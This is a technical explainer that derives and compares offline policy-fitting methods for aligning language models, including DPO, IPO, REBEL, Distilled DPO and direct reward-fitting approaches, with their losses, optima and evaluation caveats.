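# Offline policy-fitting methods for aligning language models: DPO, REBEL, SimPO and absolute-reward fitting compared

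## The objective these methods share and its exact solution

Offline policy fitting is a family of methods for the last stage of training a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and follows instructions. The methods aim to make its answers score higher on some measure of quality, such as human preference or the share of tests that a program passes. They use a stored collection of prompts and answers, and the model generates no new text during training.

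The best known of these methods is DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) replaced those preferences with differences between numerical rewards. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) kept the preferences but changed how the loss scores an answer. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) fitted the reward of one answer at a time. DPO, REBEL and QRPO all start from the same optimisation problem, whose exact solution fits on one line, while SimPO deliberately departs from that problem.

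### What training changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. This distribution is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training changes θ, which shifts probability from some answers to others.

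Training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model as the reference policy, π_ref, and the training objective penalises the policy being trained for moving away from it.

Each training record holds a prompt, one or more answers, and a judgement of them. The judgement may be a preference label, which marks the better of two answers, or a reward R(x,y), which is a number for a single answer. Rewards for chat usually come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human or machine judgements. Rewards for programming tasks can be measured more directly. Matrenok and colleagues ran each program against a set of tests (about 100 for a typical problem) and used the pass rate as the reward.

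### The KL-regularised objective

The problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ R(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over those same answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities move apart.

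Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the policy's answers and keeps them close to the kind the reward model learned from. The reward model is accurate only near those answers, so a policy that strays far from them can get high scores for bad text.

The weight β penalises distance from the reference policy, so a large β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference, while a small β lets it move far away for a modest gain in reward. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since multiplying all rewards and β by the same constant leaves the optimum unchanged. Comparing β across methods is therefore risky. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default for DPO and 0.5 for summarisation, while Matrenok and colleagues tried values from 0.0003 to 0.003 for QRPO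 on chat. SimPO has no KL term, so its β, which Meng and colleagues recommend setting between 2.0 and 2.5, is a scale factor rather than a KL weight.

### Deriving the optimal policy

The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in full, needs only algebra and one standard inequality. It treats each prompt separately and allows π to be any distribution over answers. Writing out the KL term turns the objective for one prompt into

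E_{y∼π} [ R(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β changes the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − R(x,y)/β ]

Since R/β is the logarithm of exp(R/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm, log[ π / (π_ref · exp(R/β)) ]. The denominator is a positive weight for each answer. These weights do not in general add up to one, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Their sum is the partition function:

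Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β )

Dividing each weight by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise, written in terms of π*, is KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at π = π*, and the maximum of the original objective for prompt x is β log Z(x).

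The result is older than its use with language models; Gao and colleagues credit it to 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

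Taking logarithms and solving for the reward inverts the formula:

R(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Policy fitting replaces the unknown optimal policy in this equation with the model being trained, then adjusts θ until the two sides agree. The log-ratio takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities that the trained model and its frozen copy assign to an existing answer. It requires π_ref(y|x) to be above zero, a condition that a standard language model meets. However, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) caution in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the resulting score is poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy.

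### Why the partition function is an obstacle

The remaining term, β log Z(x), is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 strings of exactly 100 tokens, and real answers are often longer. In principle, one could estimate Z(x) by sampling, because it equals the average of exp(R/β) over answers drawn from the reference policy. But the exponential gives enormous weight to rare answers with high rewards, and a modest sample will usually miss them. A method that fits single rewards cannot omit the term, because every target would then be wrong by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.

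The problem is manageable because Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so subtracting one answer's equation from the other's cancels it. DPO and REBEL both use this cancellation. QRPO instead transforms the reward so that Z(x) has a known value.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of reward to every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs the addition. Exact reward differences between all possible answers would thus determine the same optimum as the rewards themselves. Any advantage of absolute rewards over differences for a given reward function must therefore come from limited data, noise, or the path that training takes.

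### Policy fitting and policy improvement

Reinforcement learning on fresh samples, which Matrenok and colleagues call policy improvement, is the more established way to pursue the same objective. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are the usual examples. In each round, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a reward function scores them, and a gradient step raises the probability of answers that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. PPO estimates the expected score with a separate network, the critic, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

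Fresh samples are necessary here because the objective averages over the policy's own answers, which change with every step. PPO therefore requires considerable memory and computation. Gao and colleagues count four large models that it must hold in memory at once (the policy, the reference policy, the critic and the reward model), and it must generate text throughout training.

The inverted equation contains no such average. It holds for each prompt and answer separately, so if π_θ equals π*, the two sides match whether a human, a stronger model or the starting model wrote the answer. A loss that measures the mismatch therefore has π* among its minima whatever the source of the training answers, which justifies using stored data.

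The justification applies to the optimal solution, which real training does not reach. A finite dataset can be used to check the equation only on the answers it contains, so the probabilities of all other answers depend on how the network generalises. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO's loss ensures closeness to the reference policy only at the optimal solution and does not keep the model close to that policy during training. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, apply an explicit KL penalty throughout training.

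The two approaches overlap. Gao and colleagues designed REBEL as an iterative method that collects new answers from the current policy in each round and pairs them with either further samples or stored text. Matrenok and colleagues count it as policy fitting because its first round already targets the optimum relative to π_ref. They also show that, in theory, N rounds with weight β, each using the previous round's optimal policy as the new reference, reach the same optimum as a single round with the smaller weight β/N, which lets the policy move further from its reference.

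### From rewards to preferences

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one, so many datasets contain only preferences. Linking these to the objective takes an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

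Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Because only the difference matters, the troublesome term in the equation, which is the same for both answers, cancels out. However, a single label records which answer won but not by how much, so it would take many comparisons to distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

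Real judgements do not always follow the model. Raheja and Pochhi point to cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to groups of annotators with different tastes, whom no single reward function can represent.

### Where the stored answers come from

Experiments on these methods use two kinds of data. One is offline answers, which come from a source other than the model being trained, such as a published dataset. UltraFeedback is one of the most common of these datasets. The version that Matrenok and colleagues used has about 61,000 training prompts, with answers from many models and ratings by GPT-4. Magpie-Air has 98,000 prompts, with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either of the two models that Matrenok and colleagues set out to train.

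The starting model generates the off-policy answers once, before training begins. Meng and colleagues drew five answers per prompt this way, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. They describe this set-up as closer to on-policy training, but the answers stay fixed while the model changes.

Offline answers may be better than anything the starting model would write, but that model may also give them very little probability. Off-policy answers are ones the model is already likely to write, so their quality is limited by what it can produce. To reduce the mismatch between offline answers and the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned that policy on the preferred answers when the model that wrote the answers was unavailable.

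### Two yardsticks

The first of the two main measurements used to compare the methods is the average reward-model score of the trained policy's answers to held-out prompts. Matrenok and colleagues use the reward model ArmoRM, which gives their Llama starting model an average score of about 0.15 on Magpie-Air prompts. They report both the raw score and a score adjusted by regression to remove the effect of answer length. Because ArmoRM also supplied the training signal, a high score is good evidence that a method optimises the reward it was given, but much weaker evidence that people would like the answers.

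The second is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The trained model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that answer length easily distorts this rate. The baseline's win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when they told it to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

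Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. On this length-controlled measure, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same three prompts. The correction is partial, because an older version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%.

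Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those models differ widely in ability, so the correlation is weak evidence that a two-point gap between two training methods applied to the same starting model is reliable. Matrenok and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.8 points for raw win rates near 50%, so sampling error alone is about as large as that gap.

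The four methods differ in the signal they take from the data, whether they keep a reference policy, and how they handle Z(x).

| Method | Signal used | Reference policy | Treatment of Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference between two answers | Yes | Cancels between the two answers |
| REBEL | Difference between two rewards | Yes | Cancels between the two answers |
| SimPO | Preference between two answers | No | Does not arise, because the score does not come from the closed-form solution |
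| QRPO | Reward of a single answer, converted to a quantile | Yes | Known exactly after the conversion |

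## How DPO and REBEL turn comparisons into training targets

DPO and REBEL both start from the inverted equation, written once for each of two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other cancels β log Z(x) and leaves

R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

The left side is the reward gap, ΔR. Putting the model being trained in place of π* turns the right side into the implicit reward gap:

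d_θ(x,y₁,y₂) = β log( π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so d_θ is zero for every pair. At the optimum, it equals ΔR for every pair. Conversely, if d_θ = ΔR for all pairs of answers to a prompt, the policy is optimal for that prompt. In that case, β times the log-ratio equals the reward plus a constant, which must be −β log Z(x) because probabilities sum to one.

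That last step needs all possible answers, but a stored pair fixes only the difference between two log-ratios. A model can raise or lower both by the same amount without changing d_θ, so the probabilities of both answers can fall while the loss improves. Matrenok and colleagues describe a related problem, in which both answers in a pair may be better than anything the model currently writes, yet the update pushes the model away from one of them.

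REBEL computes ΔR from a reward function, while DPO has to infer it from preference labels.

### DPO fits the probability of a preference

Rafailov and colleagues replace ΔR with d_θ in the Bradley-Terry probability σ(ΔR) and then choose the weights θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( d_θ(x,y_w,y_l) ) ]

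This is the usual loss for training a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that the score comes from the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate network, so training the scorer also trains the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of the form β log(π/π_ref). For any reward R, subtracting β log Z(x) gives a function that produces the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and this function equals β log(π*/π_ref). The result also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two answers, so DPO has a version for ranked lists.

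The gradient of the loss shows what training does to each pair:

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(−d_θ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The factor σ(−d_θ) scales each pair's update. It is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the loser would be preferred, and it equals one half for every pair at the start. It approaches one for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong and zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that still need correcting. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this factor, when all pairs are weighted equally.

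The KL weight β acts through the same factor. When β is small, the log-ratios must change a lot before d_θ becomes large, so the push stays strong for longer.

### Where DPO's loss has its minimum

Suppose many judges compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefers y₁. The average loss for this pair, with d for the implicit reward gap, is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log( 1 − σ(d) )

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, and its second derivative is always positive, so the only minimum is where σ(d) = p, or d = log( p/(1 − p) ). If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, then p = σ(ΔR) and the minimum is at d = ΔR. DPO can then recover the size of the reward gap from votes alone, given enough of them.

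When the votes are unanimous, however, p = 1 and the derivative is σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every finite d. The loss therefore keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, and it has no finite minimiser. Unanimity is also the normal case in practice. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, or at most a few. A single label makes the observed share 0 or 1 even if only 60% of judges would have agreed with it.

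Fisch and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified setting in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. In this setting, every global minimum of DPO's loss has an infinite gap on every training pair, for any KL weight β above zero. The choice of β can slow the approach to that solution but cannot change it. The losing answers end with zero probability, while the winners need only a nonzero probability, so almost all the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data.

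A real network shares its parameters across answers, so a label on one pair also moves the gaps on similar pairs. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps. Both keep the gap finite, but neither is part of the objective, so the length of training and the learning rate act as a hidden form of regularisation. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, because the models have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs.

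### IPO replaces the unbounded target with a fixed one

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, responded to this weakness with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It uses the same preference pairs as DPO but a squared loss with a fixed target:

L_IPO = E[ ( d_θ(x,y_w,y_l) − 1/2 )² ]

The target for the gap between the two answers' log-ratios is 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight (τ in the original notation). The gradient widens the gap when it is below the target, as in DPO, and narrows it when it is above.

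The target comes from a more general objective, which maximises the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) minus the KL penalty. Here y is the policy's answer, y' is an answer from a fixed comparison policy, p is the probability that y wins, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the optimal policy, which has the same form as before but with the average of Ψ in place of the reward. Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ), gives DPO if the Bradley-Terry model holds. DPO's target is unbounded because the log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1.

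IPO sets Ψ(p) = p instead. An answer's effective reward is then its average chance of winning, which lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy cannot favour one answer over another by more than a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference. If one answer in a pair gets a share p of the votes, the squared loss is smallest at d = p − 1/2, so the gap is one half when the votes are unanimous for that answer and zero when they are evenly split.

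The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. It also reports a synthetic bandit experiment (a toy problem with a small set of possible answers) in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not. Such an experiment confirms the mathematics but cannot show how often overfitting harms a large network.

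IPO controls the ratio between two probabilities but doesn't constrain either one individually, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so the problem caused by the cancellation remains. Its fixed target can also be too small to correct a strong initial bias. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy's log-probability for the losing answer exceeds that for the winning answer by more than the target gap, a model with zero IPO loss still assigns the losing answer a higher probability.

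Fisch and colleagues identify a third problem, which arises when the data contain several comparisons among the same answers. Suppose judges prefer B to A and C to B. Fitting these two pairs exactly puts C's score above A's by twice the target gap. IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so adding a label that C beats A shrinks the distance between their scores to four thirds of the target, even though that label agrees with the other two.

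### REBEL fits the size of the difference

With a reward function available, there is no need to infer ΔR from votes. Gao and colleagues regress the implicit reward gap directly on the measured one:

L_REBEL = E[ ( d_θ(x,y₁,y₂) − ΔR )² ]

They write 1/η where the formulas here have β. The gradient is

∇L_REBEL = 2β E[ ( d_θ − ΔR ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y₁|x) − ∇log π_θ(y₂|x) ) ]

For a single pair, REBEL's gradient lies along the same line as those of DPO and IPO, since all three losses depend on θ only through d_θ. The losses differ in the number that multiplies this direction, which in REBEL is the remaining error. At the start of training d_θ is zero, so REBEL's update is proportional to the reward gap, and a pair with nearly equal rewards has almost no effect. If REBEL's predicted gap later overshoots ΔR, the error changes sign and the update reverses. In DPO, every pair starts with the same multiplier,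 however close the two rewards are.

The squared loss for a pair is smallest at d = ΔR, which is finite whenever the rewards are. If the measured rewards contain random noise, the loss is smallest at their average difference. Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy minimising this loss also solves the KL-regularised objective if the training distribution covers every prompt and every pair of possible answers. The proof does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward can be any finite, deterministic score.

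### REBEL as an iterative algorithm

The published method repeats this regression many times. Each round t has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and draw one answer to each from the current policy π_t.
2. Draw a second answer from a base distribution μ, which can be a stored dataset or π_t itself.
3. Score both answers with the reward function.
4. Minimise the squared loss with π_t in the role of the reference policy, and use the result as π_{t+1}.

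The reference therefore moves with the policy. Each round solves a KL-regularised problem whose penalty measures distance from the previous policy, so it limits the size of one step and does not tie the model to its starting point. If every regression were exact, round t would give

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( ηR(x,y) )

T exact rounds are equivalent to one round with a KL weight T times smaller, so the number of rounds also affects how strongly the policy is regularised.

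This update is called mirror descent. It limits each step by a distance suited to the problem, here the KL divergence between successive policies, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses the straight-line distance between parameters. Gao and colleagues use existing theory to show that, with exact updates, the average reward never falls from one round to the next, each step has a bounded KL divergence if rewards are bounded, and the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

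Moving the reference is a deliberate choice. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao et al., 2024) describes a related method that keeps the penalty anchored to the initial policy. Gao and colleagues object that this makes steady improvement hard to prove, because successive policies can move around the initial policy without converging.

The second link is to the natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that Kakade introduced in 2001. Equal changes to different weights can alter a model's answers by very different amounts. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds when the weights move in each direction. Each step then changes the model's behaviour only slightly, even if some weights change a lot.

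Gao and colleagues derive this update from REBEL by replacing the log-ratio with its linear approximation around the current weights. The loss becomes an ordinary least-squares problem, and its smallest solution is the natural policy gradient step, with each answer's reward measured relative to the current policy's average. The Fisher matrix is impractical to invert for a model with billions of weights, so REBEL runs standard gradient descent on the original loss instead.

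The same calculation on a finite dataset shows a benefit of pairing. The update uses each answer's reward minus its partner's reward, so the partner's reward acts as a baseline. This reduces the gradient noise from prompts on which all answers score high.

Exact regression is unrealistic, so Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that tolerates errors. Let ε be an upper bound on the mean squared error of the regression on the kind of data used in each round. With a suitable η, at least one of the T policies has an average reward that falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by no more than the order of

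√(1/T) + √(C·ε)

C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for an answer and the base distribution's. The second term is useful only if the base distribution gives reasonable probability to the answers the comparison policy would produce.

The iterative theory mostly does not apply to REBEL as an offline method. Offline comparisons, such as the one by Matrenok and colleagues, use only the first iteration, with a fixed reference policy and a fixed set of answers. With T = 1, the first term of the bound does not shrink, and stored answers from other models violate the assumption that one answer in each pair comes from the current policy. Exact regression on all pairs still gives π*.

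The distinction also affects how to read the original experiments. In the main summarisation test, Gao and colleagues trained REBEL on pairs of answers drawn from the current policy in every round but trained DPO on a stored preference dataset, so any difference in results combines the effects of the loss and the fresh samples. Their iterative DPO baseline is a closer match because it uses DPO's loss in the same sampling loop. A separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the most informative for the offline question. In the first iteration, REBEL and DPO used the same pairs, each made of the best and worst of five answers from the starting model, but only REBEL used the size of the reward gap in each pair.

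Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles among three answers. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that one answer beats another. In each round, an answer's reward is based on how often it beats answers from the current policy. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Because the current policy changes every round, this version depends on iteration and has no single offline target.

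### Distilled DPO and its ensemble

The same squared loss also works purely offline, and Fisch and colleagues independently developed this method under the name Distilled DPO. They first train a reward model on the preference data and use it to score the stored answers. Then they fit the policy to the score differences within each pair, with the starting model as a fixed reference. Scoring happens once, before policy training begins, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. For a given reward function and set of pairs, this is the same regression as the first iteration of REBEL.

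Using a reward model's scores removes DPO's infinite targets because the scores are finite. However, part of the problem moves to training the reward model, since the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum at any finite difference in scores for pairs with unanimous labels. Fisch and colleagues still see a practical advantage in a separate reward model because it is easier to regularise, and they cite earlier findings that such models generalise better than the implicit rewards DPO learns.

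A single reward model may still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues add a version with several. Its objective is pessimistic: the policy should improve on the reference even according to the least favourable reward model in the set. They show that the solution is one of the policies that are optimal for an individual reward model, specifically the one closest to the reference policy. The practical loss is

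min_i L_distill(R_i) + γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

For each batch, the first term selects the reward model that the policy already matches best. The second term adds caution by averaging over the reference policy's answers, unlike the KL penalty in the main objective, so it becomes large when the trained policy gives very little probability to text that the reference would write. A small set of reward models may contain no good approximation to human judgement, whereas a very varied set keeps the policy close to the reference, since almost any change is penalised by at least one model.

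To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues built a summarisation task with a known length bias. They used an "oracle" reward model to relabel all the preference pairs and later to judge the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 examples from these pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different degree of length bias.

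When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distilled variants beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. This was the harder condition because the oracle favours longer summaries. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, a single reward model gave the best results. Adding the KL term to DPO's loss also makes its optimum finite in theory, but it did no better than the distilled variants. This suggests that fitting explicit rewards accounted for much of the gain.

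The ensemble's success depended on knowing the bias in advance. Its members differed in exactly the property under test, and the policy often matched the reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no improvement. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the ensemble-trained model beat the starting model in 65.8% of cases, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, Distilled DPO with one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

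### What each loss keeps of the reward

In the table, p is the share of votes for y₁ and d is the implicit reward gap. The multiplier is how strongly one training step raises the log-probability of y₁ relative to y₂ when y₁ is the labelled winner or has the higher reward.

| Loss | Signal for a pair | Gap d at the minimum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which answer won | log( p/(1 − p) ), infinite if p = 1 | βσ(−d), always positive |
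| IPO | Which answer won | p − 1/2, so never more than 1/2 | 2β(1/2 − d), negative past the target |
| REBEL and Distilled DPO | Difference between two rewards | ΔR | 2β(ΔR − d), negative past the target |

DPO and IPO can learn the size of a reward gap only if judges sometimes disagree, either about the same pair or about pairs similar enough for the network to generalise between them. Human votes provide some of this disagreement. Reward-model labels provide none if the higher-scoring response always wins. Meng and colleagues built their pairs this way, and the DPO baseline in the Llama-3 test used labels made the same way. A reward gap of 0.001 then produces the same label as a gap of 10, and DPO's target is infinite for both. This puts DPO at a disadvantage in any comparison where a reward model supplies the signal.

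However, when the original data are human preferences, REBEL cannot use them directly. It needs a reward model trained on them, which adds no judgements beyond those DPO uses. The reward model estimates how much better one answer is than another by pooling preferences across similar answers. These estimates help only to the extent that this pooling works better in a separate network than in the policy.

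### Reward scale and reward errors

Rescaling the reward does not change which of two responses scores higher, so it does not affect the labels that DPO and IPO train on. It does change REBEL's targets, so β needs retuning for each reward model. Retuning cannot correct for a reward model whose scores spread widely on some prompts and narrowly on others, because the same β applies to every prompt.

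If the reward model overrates both answers to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels along with Z(x) and does not affect REBEL. Random errors partly average out over many pairs. But a systematic bias toward longer answers or a particular style remains in the reward gap, and REBEL's regression fits it just as it fits a real difference in quality. The bias also enters DPO's labels whenever it changes which answer wins.

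A small β magnifies any remaining error in the reward gap. An error of e shifts the target for the log-ratio gap by e/β, so an error of 5β changes the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of about 150.

The two losses differ most in which errors harm training. If two answers are nearly equal and a small scoring error reverses their order, REBEL's target is slightly wrong but still close to zero, while DPO gets a wrong label that counts as much as any other. DPO's weighting can then amplify the error, because as the model learns from the rest of the data to rank the pair correctly, its ranking contradicts the label and the pair's multiplier rises towards the maximum.

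Rare but very large scoring errors are the more serious problem for REBEL. REBEL's multiplier grows with the remaining error and has no upper limit, so a few answers scored far too high can dominate a batch. DPO's multiplier never exceeds β, however extreme the score behind the label. Gao and colleagues leave open whether a different loss, such as cross-entropy, would work better than squared loss.

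## How absolute rewards can be fitted directly

DPO and REBEL need two answers to every prompt to cancel β log Z(x). Much feedback covers only one answer, such as a chatbot user's thumbs up or down on a reply, or a test suite's grade for a program. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that such data are more abundant and cheaper to collect than preferences. A method that uses single-answer data directly has to keep β log Z(x) and find a value for it.

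### One equation per answer

Putting the model being trained in place of π* in the inverted equation and squaring the mismatch between its two sides gives the pointwise regression:

L = E[ ( R(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

The first two terms form the target. Before training, the log-ratio is zero, so the first update raises an answer's probability if the target is positive and lowers it if the target is negative. The gradient from that answer reaches zero when β times its log-ratio equals the target. β log Z(x) is therefore the threshold that a reward must exceed for the answer to become more likely.

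This threshold is also the maximum value of the KL-regularised objective for the prompt, so it lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest available reward. It is close to the average when β is very large and close to the highest reward when β is very small.

The pointwise regression gives each answer its own target, which prevents the joint drift that REBEL's pairs allow, at least for answers in the dataset. However, it needs an accurate constant for each prompt. If the constant is too high by e, the target log-ratio of every answer to that prompt is too low by e/β.

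This kind of error is mostly harmless in reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers. Richemond and colleagues point out that this gradient does not average to zero over stored answers from another source, so a wrong constant biases offline training.

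### Why sampling the constant fails

Z(x) is an average over the reference policy's answers, and each answer enters it only through its reward:

Z(x) = E[ exp(r/β) ]

where r is the reward of a random answer from the reference policy. Statisticians call E[exp(tr)] the moment generating function of r, and Z(x) is its value at t = 1/β. Z(x) thus depends on the prompt only through the distribution of the reference policy's rewards. For many standard distributions, the function has a known formula. No formula can cover arbitrary rewards, however, since different reward distributions have different moment generating functions.

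When the distribution is unknown, one has to estimate Z(x) from a sample of n answers. Matrenok and colleagues analyse this for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. The variance of exp(r/β), divided by its squared mean, is

e^(σ²/β²) − 1

and averaging n samples divides this by n. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the relative variance is about e^100, so it takes about e^100 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of Z(x) itself. Matrenok and colleagues give this number as roughly 10^40. The correct conversion is 2.7 × 10^43, so their figure is too low by a factor of about 2,700. It looks like a loose rounding of the exponent and makes no practical difference.

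The variance is a slightly misleading guide to how a small sample fails, because the loss uses log Z(x) instead of Z(x). In this example, the true value of β log Z(x) is σ²/(2β) = 5. Most of Z(x) comes from answers with rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference policy produces about once in 10^23 answers. Without any such answer, the estimate depends almost entirely on the best answer in the sample. Ten sampled answers give an estimate of about 1.3 on average, which varies by only about 0.6 between sets of ten. A million sampled answers give about 3.5.

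The main problem is therefore a large downward bias. With a threshold of 1.3, about 10% of the reference policy's answers would gain probability, compared with about one in 3.5 million at the true threshold. Matrenok and colleagues derive a formula for the noise in β log Z(x), but it assumes far more than e^(σ²/β²) samples, so it does not apply to an estimate from ten samples.

Sampling can work when β is large compared with σ, the spread of the rewards. If the two are equal, the relative variance is only 1.7, and a few dozen samples give a usable estimate. If σ is three times β, the relative variance is about 8,100.

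### Learning the constant with the policy

In Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), Richemond and colleagues replace β log Z(x) in the regression with the output of a second network, V(x), and train both networks on the same squared loss. (They write τ for the KL weight β.) They prove that the optimal policy and the true value of β log Z(x) are the only pair with zero loss, provided that the data cover every answer the reference policy can give. This is because every log-ratio equals (R − V)/β at zero loss, and only one value of V then makes the policy's probabilities sum to one.

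Real datasets fall far short of that coverage. Suppose a dataset has one answer per prompt and V is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately. Training can then reach zero loss by setting V(x) to the recorded reward, without changing the policy. DRO avoids this only to the extent that V must generalise across prompts or that several answers share a prompt.

Richemond and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In shorter runs with the smaller model, the version with two separate networks beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons, against 55.5% for the version with one shared network. Restricting V to a single value per batch lowered the two-network version's win rate to 72.1%, which suggests that letting V vary within a batch helps.

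Their main baseline was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and its loss is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. Richemond and colleagues say it assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. Matrenok and colleagues say it drops Z altogether, which is legitimate because KTO is no longer designed to reach the KL-regularised optimum.

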